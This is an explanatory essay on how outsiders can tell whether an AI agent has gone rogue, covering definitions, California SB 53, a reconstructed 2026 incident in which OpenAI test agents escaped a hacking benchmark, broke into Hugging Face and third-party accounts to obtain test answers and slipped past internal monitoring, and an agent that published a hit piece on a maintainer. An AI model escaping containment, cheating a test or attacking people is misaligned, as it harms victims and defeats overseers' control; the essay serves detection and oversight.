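# Whether outside observers can verify that an AI agent is rogue

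## The proposed criteria and the people who would have to check them

A rogue AI agent, loosely defined, is one that has escaped the control of the people responsible for it or departed from their intentions. Writers on AI safety used the term for years before it made headlines in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had attacked outside organisations. The term still has no settled meaning. Some writers reserve it for software that copies itself between machines and pays its own bills, while others apply it to an office assistant that reads files it wasn't meant to read. The difference matters to people who have to act without seeing inside the agent, such as a cloud company with an unusual customer or someone who gets a threatening message that may have come from a machine.

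### An ordinary agent and the parties around it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads its instructions and a record of events so far, then proposes an action, such as opening a web page, running code or sending a message. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

For example, an online bicycle parts shop might pay a freelance developer to set up an agent that compares suppliers' prices every night, rewrites the shop's listings and orders whatever is running low. The freelancer, who sets up the agent and keeps it running, is its operator. The shop is its owner, meaning the party answerable for it. Usually one person or company is both. The agent's own program, with its passwords and notes, sits on a server that the freelancer rents from a cloud company, the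 host. The language model runs on the servers of a model vendor. Whenever the agent needs to choose a step, its program sends the vendor a request over the internet, and the model sends back text. Network operators carry the traffic. The suppliers see visits to their websites and then orders.

Each party sees only part of this. The cloud company knows whose card pays for the server but may not know what the program on it is for. The model vendor receives the agent's instructions, but a supplier who gets a strange order cannot read them. The parties involved also vary with the set-up. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, sorts agents into four kinds of set-up: those that an enterprise runs in the cloud, those built into a subscription software service, hybrids, and those that run entirely on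 local machines. When an operator hosts the model locally, no model vendor has any logs.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent like the shop's "resource-dependent". A human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end it just by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. Most of the proposed criteria for calling an agent rogue are based on whether one of these ties to the sponsor has been broken.

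### What would make the agent rogue

The most demanding definition concerns agents that nobody can switch off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described this threat in 2024 as rogue replication, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for the claim that self-copying lets AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight. In the definition given by *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent or a small group of them becomes able to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population outlives its original task and runs without authorisation from any principal, meaning anyone on whose behalf it could be acting. The bicycle shop's agent would qualify if it had rented more servers, put working copies of itself on them, survived the freelancer's attempts to stop it and kept ordering brake pads after the shop closed.

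That definition combines several conditions, which other writers treat separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists properties from the literature on loss of control. Besides agency and replication, the list includes self-preservation (attempts to resist shutdown), power-seeking, persuasion, situational awareness and reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not want). Several of these are tendencies of a model, whereas rogue replication is a situation in the world. An agent might have a strong tendency to resist shutdown but never show it because nobody tried to shut it down.

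Definitions of self-copying differ on whether the copy must include the model itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) says an agent replicates when it deploys a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, and the replica must include the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Qu and colleagues say an agent reproduces by sending its code and configuration to a newly rented machine, even if the copy keeps paying a vendor to use the model. If the shop's agent did this, it would have replicated by their definition but not by the stricter one. Under both definitions, the main difference between replication and ordinary operation is that no human decided to make the copy, since cloud software routinely starts extra copies of itself when traffic rises.

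Self-funding is the criterion with an actual formula. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, say a week, at least covers its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference here means calls to the language model, and retries means the waste from failed attempts. The condition marks Level 2 on a four-level scale. A Level 1 agent relies on its sponsor's accounts. A Level 2 agent holds money and breaks even but still depends on a particular host or account, so shutting down one instance can disable it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent starts new copies faster than others take them down. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own tools and strategies as conditions change, and only at this level is an agent fully "self-sovereign" in the paper's sense.

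An agent can fund itself and still have an owner who collects the profits. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns of a spreading population of agents "that no one owns", and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps running after its operator loses interest or disappears. But they also describe arrangements in which the developer shares a wallet with the agent's copies or takes a cut of their surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent copies because developers have a financial incentive to set them up.

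Security practitioners use "rogue" to mean something much closer to everyday office life. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025, and its tenth entry is "Rogue Agents". The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it as compromised or misaligned agents acting maliciously while appearing legitimate. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, emphasizes departure from an agent's "intended function or authorized scope".

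The lesson's example is a fictional agent named Indexer, whose job is to catalogue documents from approved repositories. It reads a planted memo about search quality and treats it as guidance for its task. It then follows links out of the approved repositories and ranks documents by how often people open them, which pushes the security advisories far down the rankings. Its permissions allow every step, and investigators find no exploit or policy violation. Indexer has an owner, stays on its server, makes no copies and earns nothing, so it fails every test for rogue replication, but it is still a clear example of a rogue agent. The criterion is broad enough to include software with no AI in it. Snyk's historical parallel is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when a faulty software update reactivated old code.

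The remaining criterion concerns the system's goals. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses "rogue AI" only for systems that have escaped human control and are pursuing their own goals, whether terminal (wanted for their own sake) or instrumental (wanted as a means to something else). Including instrumental goals makes the criterion broad, because an agent whose only terminal goal is to finish its assigned task may still adopt an instrumental goal, such as getting hold of a password, that conflicts with what its operator wants.

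*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts cases by what happened and expressly leaves out why AI systems go rogue. It distinguishes four types: breaking in, which is unauthorised access to someone else's system; breaking out of the environment meant to contain the agent; full escape; and infiltration as an insider. Sourbut considers the first two to have already happened and the other two to be hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". How many cases count depends on the definition. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world case of loss of control. The same paper describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was assigned a routine bug fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Snyk's definition would arguably cover that agent.

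### Whether an agent can go rogue while doing its job

These definitions came into public dispute in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out and searched the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, for the test's answers. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said that the agent had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating, and had not gone rogue. Oli Buckley, another professor of cybersecurity, argued the same in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, comparing the case to telling a dog to fetch a ball and leaving the garden gate open, after which it may bring one back from the park. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator as saying that agents in an Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

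Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with that last claim. He told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it describes behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly a forbidden way to pass the test. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but objects to the comfort people take from them. He draws a comparison with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that wrecks the world by relentlessly and competently following its order to make paperclips, without ever changing its goal. If that machine "didn't go rogue" either, the phrase is no longer a reason to relax. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also grants that the AI in some sense did as it was told, but still calls it a misaligned AI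 going rogue.

Much of this disagreement disappears once each speaker's criterion is stated. Buckley and Woodward ask whether the agent acquired a new ultimate aim. Hobbhahn asks whether it stayed within what its operator allowed, and on that question he has the stronger argument, because an order to pass a test does not include permission to steal the answers. Both sides, though, rely on facts from inside OpenAI about what its staff intended and what the model was trying to achieve. Hugging Face, the victim, could not at first identify who or what had attacked it.

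Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects for a different reason. She blames the incident on neglected engineering practice and thinks talk of machines with autonomy or intent helps the company escape responsibility. Her objection is relevant to the ownership criterion because these agents had an owner throughout, and a word that suggests they had none can help that owner avoid blame.

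### The definitions in California law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts similar ideas into law. It requires the developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the kinds of incident in its analysis of the nearly final bill. One is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Another is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several things, including "evading the control of its frontier developer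 or user".

These clauses are narrower than the everyday word. An agent that operates outside anyone's control for a month but injures nobody falls outside the loss-of-control clause. Applying the clauses also requires inside knowledge. Someone has to know that the developer or user tried to control the model and failed before saying that it evaded control, and has to know what monitoring was in place and whether a test was under way before saying that it deceived its developer. The duty to report accordingly falls on the developer that trained the model, which has 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The bicycle shop, its freelancer and their cloud host have no duty to report.

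The state's Office of Emergency Services must still give members of the public a way to report incidents, according to the digest of the enacted law published by the law firm Sidley. The committee's analysis says a report has to include why the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with the internal use of a frontier model. Someone outside the company would struggle to provide either. The Office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

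### Four observers and their decisions

An outside observer is anyone who must judge an agent without access to its model, prompts or reasoning, or to its operator's private records. The model vendor is not an outside observer because it receives the prompts, and it often has the information that outside observers lack. Bollinger and colleagues remark that cloud providers and model vendors are the companies best placed to see an agent's traces, but are not the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks.

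A cloud provider has to decide whether to suspend a customer. Suspension would stop the bicycle shop's agent entirely, because its whole program sits on one rented server, but it would remove only one of several copies of an agent at Level 3 of Qu and colleagues' scale. A mistaken suspension freezes an innocent shop's listings. Suspension can also destroy evidence if the provider is careless. Snyk advises companies to quarantine a suspect agent with its memory, recent actions and working context intact, which is impossible once the provider has wiped the machine.

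Network operators, from internet providers to the team that runs a university's network, decide whether to block traffic. They can do this without access to the agent. Blocking an address can also cut off bystanders, because many unrelated customers may share it. Ownership and motive matter little to this decision, because a flood of harmful requests is worth stopping whoever sent it.

The criteria matter much more to an incident responder, the specialist who works out what happened after a break-in and has to report it to the victim's management, the police, a regulator or the company whose model seems to be involved. If the responder blames a criminal with an AI tool, the police look for a person. If the responder blames an agent that overstepped a test, someone contacts the laboratory. If the responder concludes that no one is in charge of the agent, there is nobody to contact, so that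 conclusion needs to be right.

Members of the public have the least evidence, usually a conversation or an account that behaves strangely, and must decide whether to warn other people. Many such warnings together can provide useful evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly, and Bollinger and colleagues credit its Loss of Control Observatory with documenting hundreds of incidents that way. But a false warning can harm someone, because the suspected account may belong to a human.

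## What outsiders could establish in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face left an unusually full record of what outside observers can find out, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a cloud host all published accounts of it. For most of a week, Hugging Face's investigators knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was, and OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own.

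### The victim's announcement

On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced that earlier in the week it had found and stopped an intruder in part of its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company stated without qualification that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from end to end. It described many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of sandboxes, which are isolated, short-lived computing environments. It also thought the attacker's software looked like a harness for security research. A harness is the ordinary program that connects a model to its tools.

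Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring raised the alarm by connecting signals from different parts of its systems. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. They had first tried commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

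Even with all this evidence, Hugging Face could not identify the model or the operator. It said the model might have been a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an open one with no restrictions, but neither was right. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that it never meant to release, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Outsiders could hardly have suspected the prototype, since only a few OpenAI employees used it.

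Both guesses also assumed that someone had set out to attack. Hugging Face wrote of an attacker "bound by no usage policy" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. That was sensible given what the company knew. Its evidence about the agent's actions would have looked much the same whether a criminal had launched the agent or a laboratory had lost track of a test.

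OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would now withdraw its complaint. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese and come from a Chinese company. Between 16 and 21 July, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out a Chinese company's involvement.

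### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of the data OpenAI kept there. OpenAI disclosed this in the technical report it published on 26 August.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill that the agents had been taking, and began shutting the test down the same day. They saw no connection with Hugging Face. The attack there had ended six days earlier, and the activity that set off the alert had played no part in it. That activity came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own research network, some of them running on a different unreleased model. Without that Sunday's break-in, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

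The investigation led responders to files that agents had stored outside the company, in an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" in its report. The account belonged to a user whose login details had leaked. From 9 to 13 July, the agents had used it to hold data, tools and credentials (passwords, access tokens and other secrets that let their holder into a system). On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them.

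Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the keys because its own investigation had found that an attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the affair is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked the victim to revoke some keys. Hugging Face then reported two further matches from its investigation: the hostname of an OpenAI server (the name other computers use to address it) and the same Organization 1 account.

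These three matches differ in strength. According to OpenAI's report, the credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is justified because leaked credentials circulate. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. The storage account is better evidence, since two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to keep their material in the same stranger's account.

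Only the hostname pointed to a particular company, OpenAI. But a company whose server appears in an attack is often another victim, so someone might have broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there. To rule that out, investigators needed OpenAI's records of what its own agents had been doing.

Hugging Face had a list of stolen credentials but could not see who else held them. OpenAI held many credentials, and its own files did not show that Hugging Face had recorded some of them as stolen. The two companies shared information because keys needed cancelling, before either had established that they were dealing with the same incident.

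OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face discovered the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking about its data, a short exchange of technical details could have settled the matter three days earlier. Hugging Face's public notice mentioned that its staff had extracted "indicators of compromise" (the addresses, accounts and file traces that let others recognise the same intruder), but it did not list them. Publishing the list could have thrown suspicion on the owner of the storage account.

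In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July. But according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's researchers later told the Black Hat security conference that the company had not connected its test with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught agents misbehaving on its own systems, but the company needed Hugging Face's records to connect them with the intrusion there.

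### Whose logs the reconstruction used

Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier reproduces, covers about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Most of the actions failed.

Most of this information came from logs the agent kept in a sandbox elsewhere on the internet, which it had taken over and used as a base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of those logs, then matched the entries against records from their own platform. This let Hugging Face describe events from 9 July, two days before the intrusion into its own servers began. Most victims could not count on recovering such logs themselves and would have to ask the outside machine's host, or the host's customer, for them.

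The log of more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face described on 16 July was probably the agent's own record of its commands. If so, the company had it before making any announcement and still could not tell who owned the agent. Such a log can list every command without naming whoever started the program.

The later account is also only partly an outsider's view. OpenAI contributed to it, and Hugging Face relied on what OpenAI had already published to describe the agent's escape from the test. By then Hugging Face could write that no human had directed the individual steps, but it could not have checked this claim about the operator's conduct from its own logs.

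Hugging Face still mistook many agents for one. It described a single agent that had to start from scratch in each short-lived environment, yet rebuilt its tools and carried on. OpenAI's staff disclosed in August that many agents had been leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board inside the company. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR (2026) and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' reasoning on OpenAI's premises, counted about 700 agents in the attack. From outside, hundreds of agents sharing notes had looked like one persistent agent. Counting them required OpenAI's records, although Hugging Face could count their actions fairly well.

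Hugging Face also had to weaken a claim about its own storage. In the first version of its account, it said the only customer content the agent had reached was the solutions to the hacking test, held in five datasets. skybrian copied that version to the discussion site Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The version that Schneier quotes a week later describes five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the test.

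### The accounts that led to bystanders

The outside sandbox ran on machines belonging to Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said on 28 July that a customer had published an endpoint (an internet address at which a program accepts requests) that let anyone who found it run code without logging in, and that the agent had found it. His statement appears in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* adds that the agent stayed inside that customer's container, its walled-off part of the system, and that no other customer's work was affected.

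Modal hosted the agent's outside base, while the models ran at OpenAI. An investigator who traced the attack to Modal and asked who held the account would have found a customer who was not running the agent. The endpoint required no login, so that customer would not have had a username for whoever used it.

The program's name made it harder for outsiders to tell who ran it. A source told Axios' *Scoop* that the agent had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym test, and Modal declined to comment. Readers could easily conclude that the researchers who built the test had left it unsecured. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it CyberGym, and it had an endpoint that the genuine CyberGym software does not provide. Modal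 presumably knows who its customer is, but the correction does not name them.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts on four services during the incident, using credentials that were already publicly exposed. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Looking up the registered holders of those accounts would not have identified the operator.

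### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before Hugging Face did. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and the next day responders found that something had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the server. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet the next day.

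According to OpenAI's report, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same gap between the team that had seen the behaviour in May and the people responding in July. The company concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI's logs contained its agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could have used them to see what the agents were doing at Hugging Face as it happened, but nobody made the connection. Until 20 July, all the company knew about the break-in came from Hugging Face's announcement. When an investigator asks a company whether an agent belongs to it, the company may therefore honestly say no and be wrong.

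Even after its admission, OpenAI did not give outsiders all of its records. Forlini points out that the company's August report leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, which matters to anyone who wants to judge independently how far the agents strayed from their instructions.

The table shows what each party knew, in chronological order. The dates for Modal and for Hugging Face's later findings are publication dates, so the companies may have known somewhat earlier.

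| Party | Date (2026) | Facts established | Facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | An autonomous agent system broke in; its log held more than 17,000 events | The model, the operator and the operator's intentions |
| OpenAI | 17 July | A service that held some of its data had suffered a break-in | Its own agents' responsibility |
| OpenAI | 19 July | Agents taking ExploitGym were attacking its internal network | Any link to Hugging Face |
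| OpenAI and Hugging Face together | 20 July | Credentials, an OpenAI hostname and a storage account matched across both investigations | The full extent of the agents' activity |
| Hugging Face | 27 July | About 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July; an outside sandbox served as the agent's base | The number of agents; who had set up the program in the sandbox |
| Modal | 28 July | The agent used a customer's open endpoint; Modal's own platform was intact | The customer's name, in public; any login identifying the visitor |
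| Hugging Face | 30 July | An unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it CyberGym | That party's identity |
| OpenAI | 26 August | Warning signs went back to May; the company's chronology of the attack and its response | The exact prompt, in public |

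## How to judge whether a criterion can be checked from outside

Hugging Face's investigators mistook hundreds of agents for one, and they might not have found the mistake by reading the log more closely. Any of the proposed criteria for a rogue agent can depend on a difference that the available records do not show, so it makes sense to ask first whether those records contain enough to tell if an agent meets the criterion.

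### The verifiability test

A vantage point is the set of records and signals that one observer can see. An observer can verify a criterion from a vantage point only if situations that meet the criterion never produce the same observations there as situations that don't. If even one situation of each kind looks the same, an observer who encounters either one can't tell whether the criterion is met.

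The proof is short. Let O(s) stand for everything the observer sees in situation s. The verdict has to come from those observations, so it is some function g of them:

V(s) = g(O(s))

If two situations s and t look the same to an observer, so that O(s) = O(t), then the observer's verdict on them must also be the same, so V(s) = V(t). If s contains a rogue agent and t does not, the verdict is wrong about one of them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general form of this for anyone who evaluates an AI system, and it applies to both a person's judgement and an automatic alarm. An observer can avoid the mistake by declining to judge either case, but then the criterion remains unverified.

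Real records rarely match exactly, so a statistical version is more useful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), which studies what AI agents can learn by looking things up before they act, calls two situations observationally equivalent if every permitted look gives results with the same probabilities in both. If the situations are only similar, the chance that an agent acts before asking its user a question can differ between them by at most the total-variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of observations. The same limit applies to an investigator's verdicts. If the distance is 0.1, a test that catches 90% of rogue agents must also flag at least 80% of innocent ones.

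If a criterion passes the verifiability test, the records contain a difference, but someone still has to notice it. OpenAI failed for days to notice such a difference in its own logs.

### An abandoned agent and one left alone

Suppose the freelancer who runs the bicycle shop's agent has paid for a year of server time in advance. The freelancer may have moved abroad and forgotten about the agent, or may know that it is running, be happy with it and see no reason to log in. In both cases, the host receives the same payment and carries the same traffic, the model vendor gets the same requests, and the suppliers get the same orders. The cases differ in what the freelancer would do if something went wrong, and no record shows that until something does.

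This problem arose in February 2026 with an AI agent that used the name MJ Rathbun and offered code to open-source projects. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down its code, the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh collected its public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and described it in a post on his blog, The Shamblog, titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but the record did not show whether an operator had ordered the attack, was watching it happen or had gone away.

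Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, and to prove their role by sending a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching key would show that the sender had access to the account, but silence would show nothing, because the operator could have lost interest or be hiding. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar problem in computer networks, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson analysed in 1985. When messages may arrive arbitrarily late, computers cannot guarantee that they will reach agreement if even one of them might fail, because the others cannot be sure whether a machine has crashed or is just slow.

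The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator describes giving "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and usually telling the agent to answer people without asking first. If that is true, the operator left MJ Rathbun largely unsupervised but had not abandoned it. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped, whereas an abandoned agent would probably have continued.

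Two situations can therefore look alike for months and then look different when something happens that needs an operator's response. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about testing models, that two hypotheses about a model can predict the same results in one evaluation but different behaviour outside it. An observer who draws a conclusion about an agent should state how long they watched and whether anything happened in that time that an operator would have responded to.

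### Four grades of evidence

The table defines four grades for how well an observer can establish a criterion. The examples come from the bicycle shop.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observable | The observer's own records settle the matter | The host sees that the shop's account has started a second server |
| Inferable with stated error | The observer's records favour one answer, with a known or estimated chance of being wrong | A supplier judges from the pattern of visits that a program is browsing its site |
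| Established only with another party's records | The observer's own records cannot settle the matter, but someone else's can | The supplier learns from the host who rents the server |
| Not established by any outsider | The situations look the same in every record that an outsider could obtain | Whether the freelancer would step in if the agent ordered the wrong parts |

The grade depends on the observer as well as the criterion. The host can observe a second server directly, but a supplier would need the host's records to know about it.

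In The Shamblog, Shambaugh's final assessment of the attack is an inference. He gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the article without its operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, not measured error rates, but they show how much doubt remains. The 59-hour record is strong evidence against a human impostor. It hardly helps to choose between the other two explanations, because an operator could have ordered the attack in one short message without changing the public record.

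Another party's records can help even when they would settle nothing by themselves, as with the credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July. In Mahran's terms, two observers who pool their records can distinguish every pair of situations that either could distinguish alone. They can therefore also answer some questions that neither could answer alone, such as whether their two lists match.

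Records of permission often belong in this grade. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) considers two changes that leave an agent in the same state, one ordered by an authorised person and the other by someone unauthorised. An evaluator who sees only the resulting state needs more information to tell them apart. Similarly, a cloud host that notices a new copy of the shop's agent needs the freelancer's or the shop's records to tell whether the freelancer approved it, because the copy looks the same either way.

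Those records may also be scattered. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An investigator would have needed logs from more than one vendor.

The last grade covers matters that sharing records would not settle, such as what the operator would have tolerated. The operator's own statement helps only as far as readers trust its anonymous author, and Shambaugh notes that it could be made up. An agent's ultimate goals may also belong in this grade. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that observers can detect an agent's behaviour but never its goals.

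### Why most alarms can be false

If rogue agents are rare, a test with a small error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it identifies an agent as rogue. Suppose 10 of a cloud provider's 1,000,000 accounts host rogue agents, and its test flags 90% of those 10 and 0.1% of the rest. The test would flag 9 accounts correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly.

- Rogue accounts flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Innocent accounts flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
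- Share of flagged accounts that are rogue: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 accounts the provider's test flags are innocent, even though the provider could truthfully advertise that the test clears 99.9% of innocent customers. People who assume a flagged account is probably guilty commit the base-rate fallacy, because they neglect how rare the condition was before the test. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which concerns systems that look for structural damage in images, warns that the problem is worst for detectors of very rare events.

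Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a system for spotting intruders needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high hit rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day never achieved a false-alarm rate below about one in a thousand, the rate in this example. The provider's test could flag no more than nine innocent accounts in the million for half of its flags to be right.

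A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged account is rogue:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, and one positive result raises them to about 0.009 to 1. A second positive result multiplies them by 900 again, to 8.1 to 1, which is a probability of about 89%. On average, the second test flags 8.1 of the 9 rogue accounts and one of the 1,000 innocent ones. When both tests must be positive, about two of the ten rogue agents go undetected.

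Two tests are independent if innocent accounts that trip the first are no more likely than other innocent accounts to trip the second. This is hard to achieve. For example, an ordinary backup program may trip both a test for activity at all hours and a test for very regular timing. Suppose the second test flags 10% of the first test's false alarms instead of 0.1%. Then 100 innocent accounts remain beside the 8.1 rogue ones, and only about 7.5% of the doubly flagged accounts are rogue. If it flags half of the false alarms, the figure falls to 1.6%. Mahran's result about pooled observers explains the drop, since an added monitor helps only if it separates cases that the existing monitors confuse. A provider would therefore do better to follow a timing test with one based on a different kind of record, such as billing, than with another timing test.

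All of this assumes that someone knows how many rogue agents there are. If the million accounts included 100 rogue agents instead of 10, about 8% of the accounts flagged by a single test would be rogue, and if they included only one, 0.1% would be. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that accounting for base rates may require estimating how common unknown attacks are. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common rogue agents are.

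### The Arcadia Impact study

In *Signals in the Noise*, published on 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues try to list what outsiders could look for using open-source intelligence, which is investigation based on public information. They spent twelve weeks in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce reviewing research and interviewing 14 practitioners, including security engineers, AI safety researchers and human rights investigators. The interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity.

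The study names 12 traces, or records that an agent's activity leaves, and rates each on feasibility and detection value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace today, allowing for agents that hide or imitate it. Detection value is how much an analyst would learn from finding it.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users that show disobedient or manipulative AI behaviour | High | High |
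| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to model vendors | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
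| Activity in public code collections, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Software vendors' security practices and lists of components | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in the way agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as carrying out a whole attack without outside help | Medium | Medium |
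| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep | Medium | Low |

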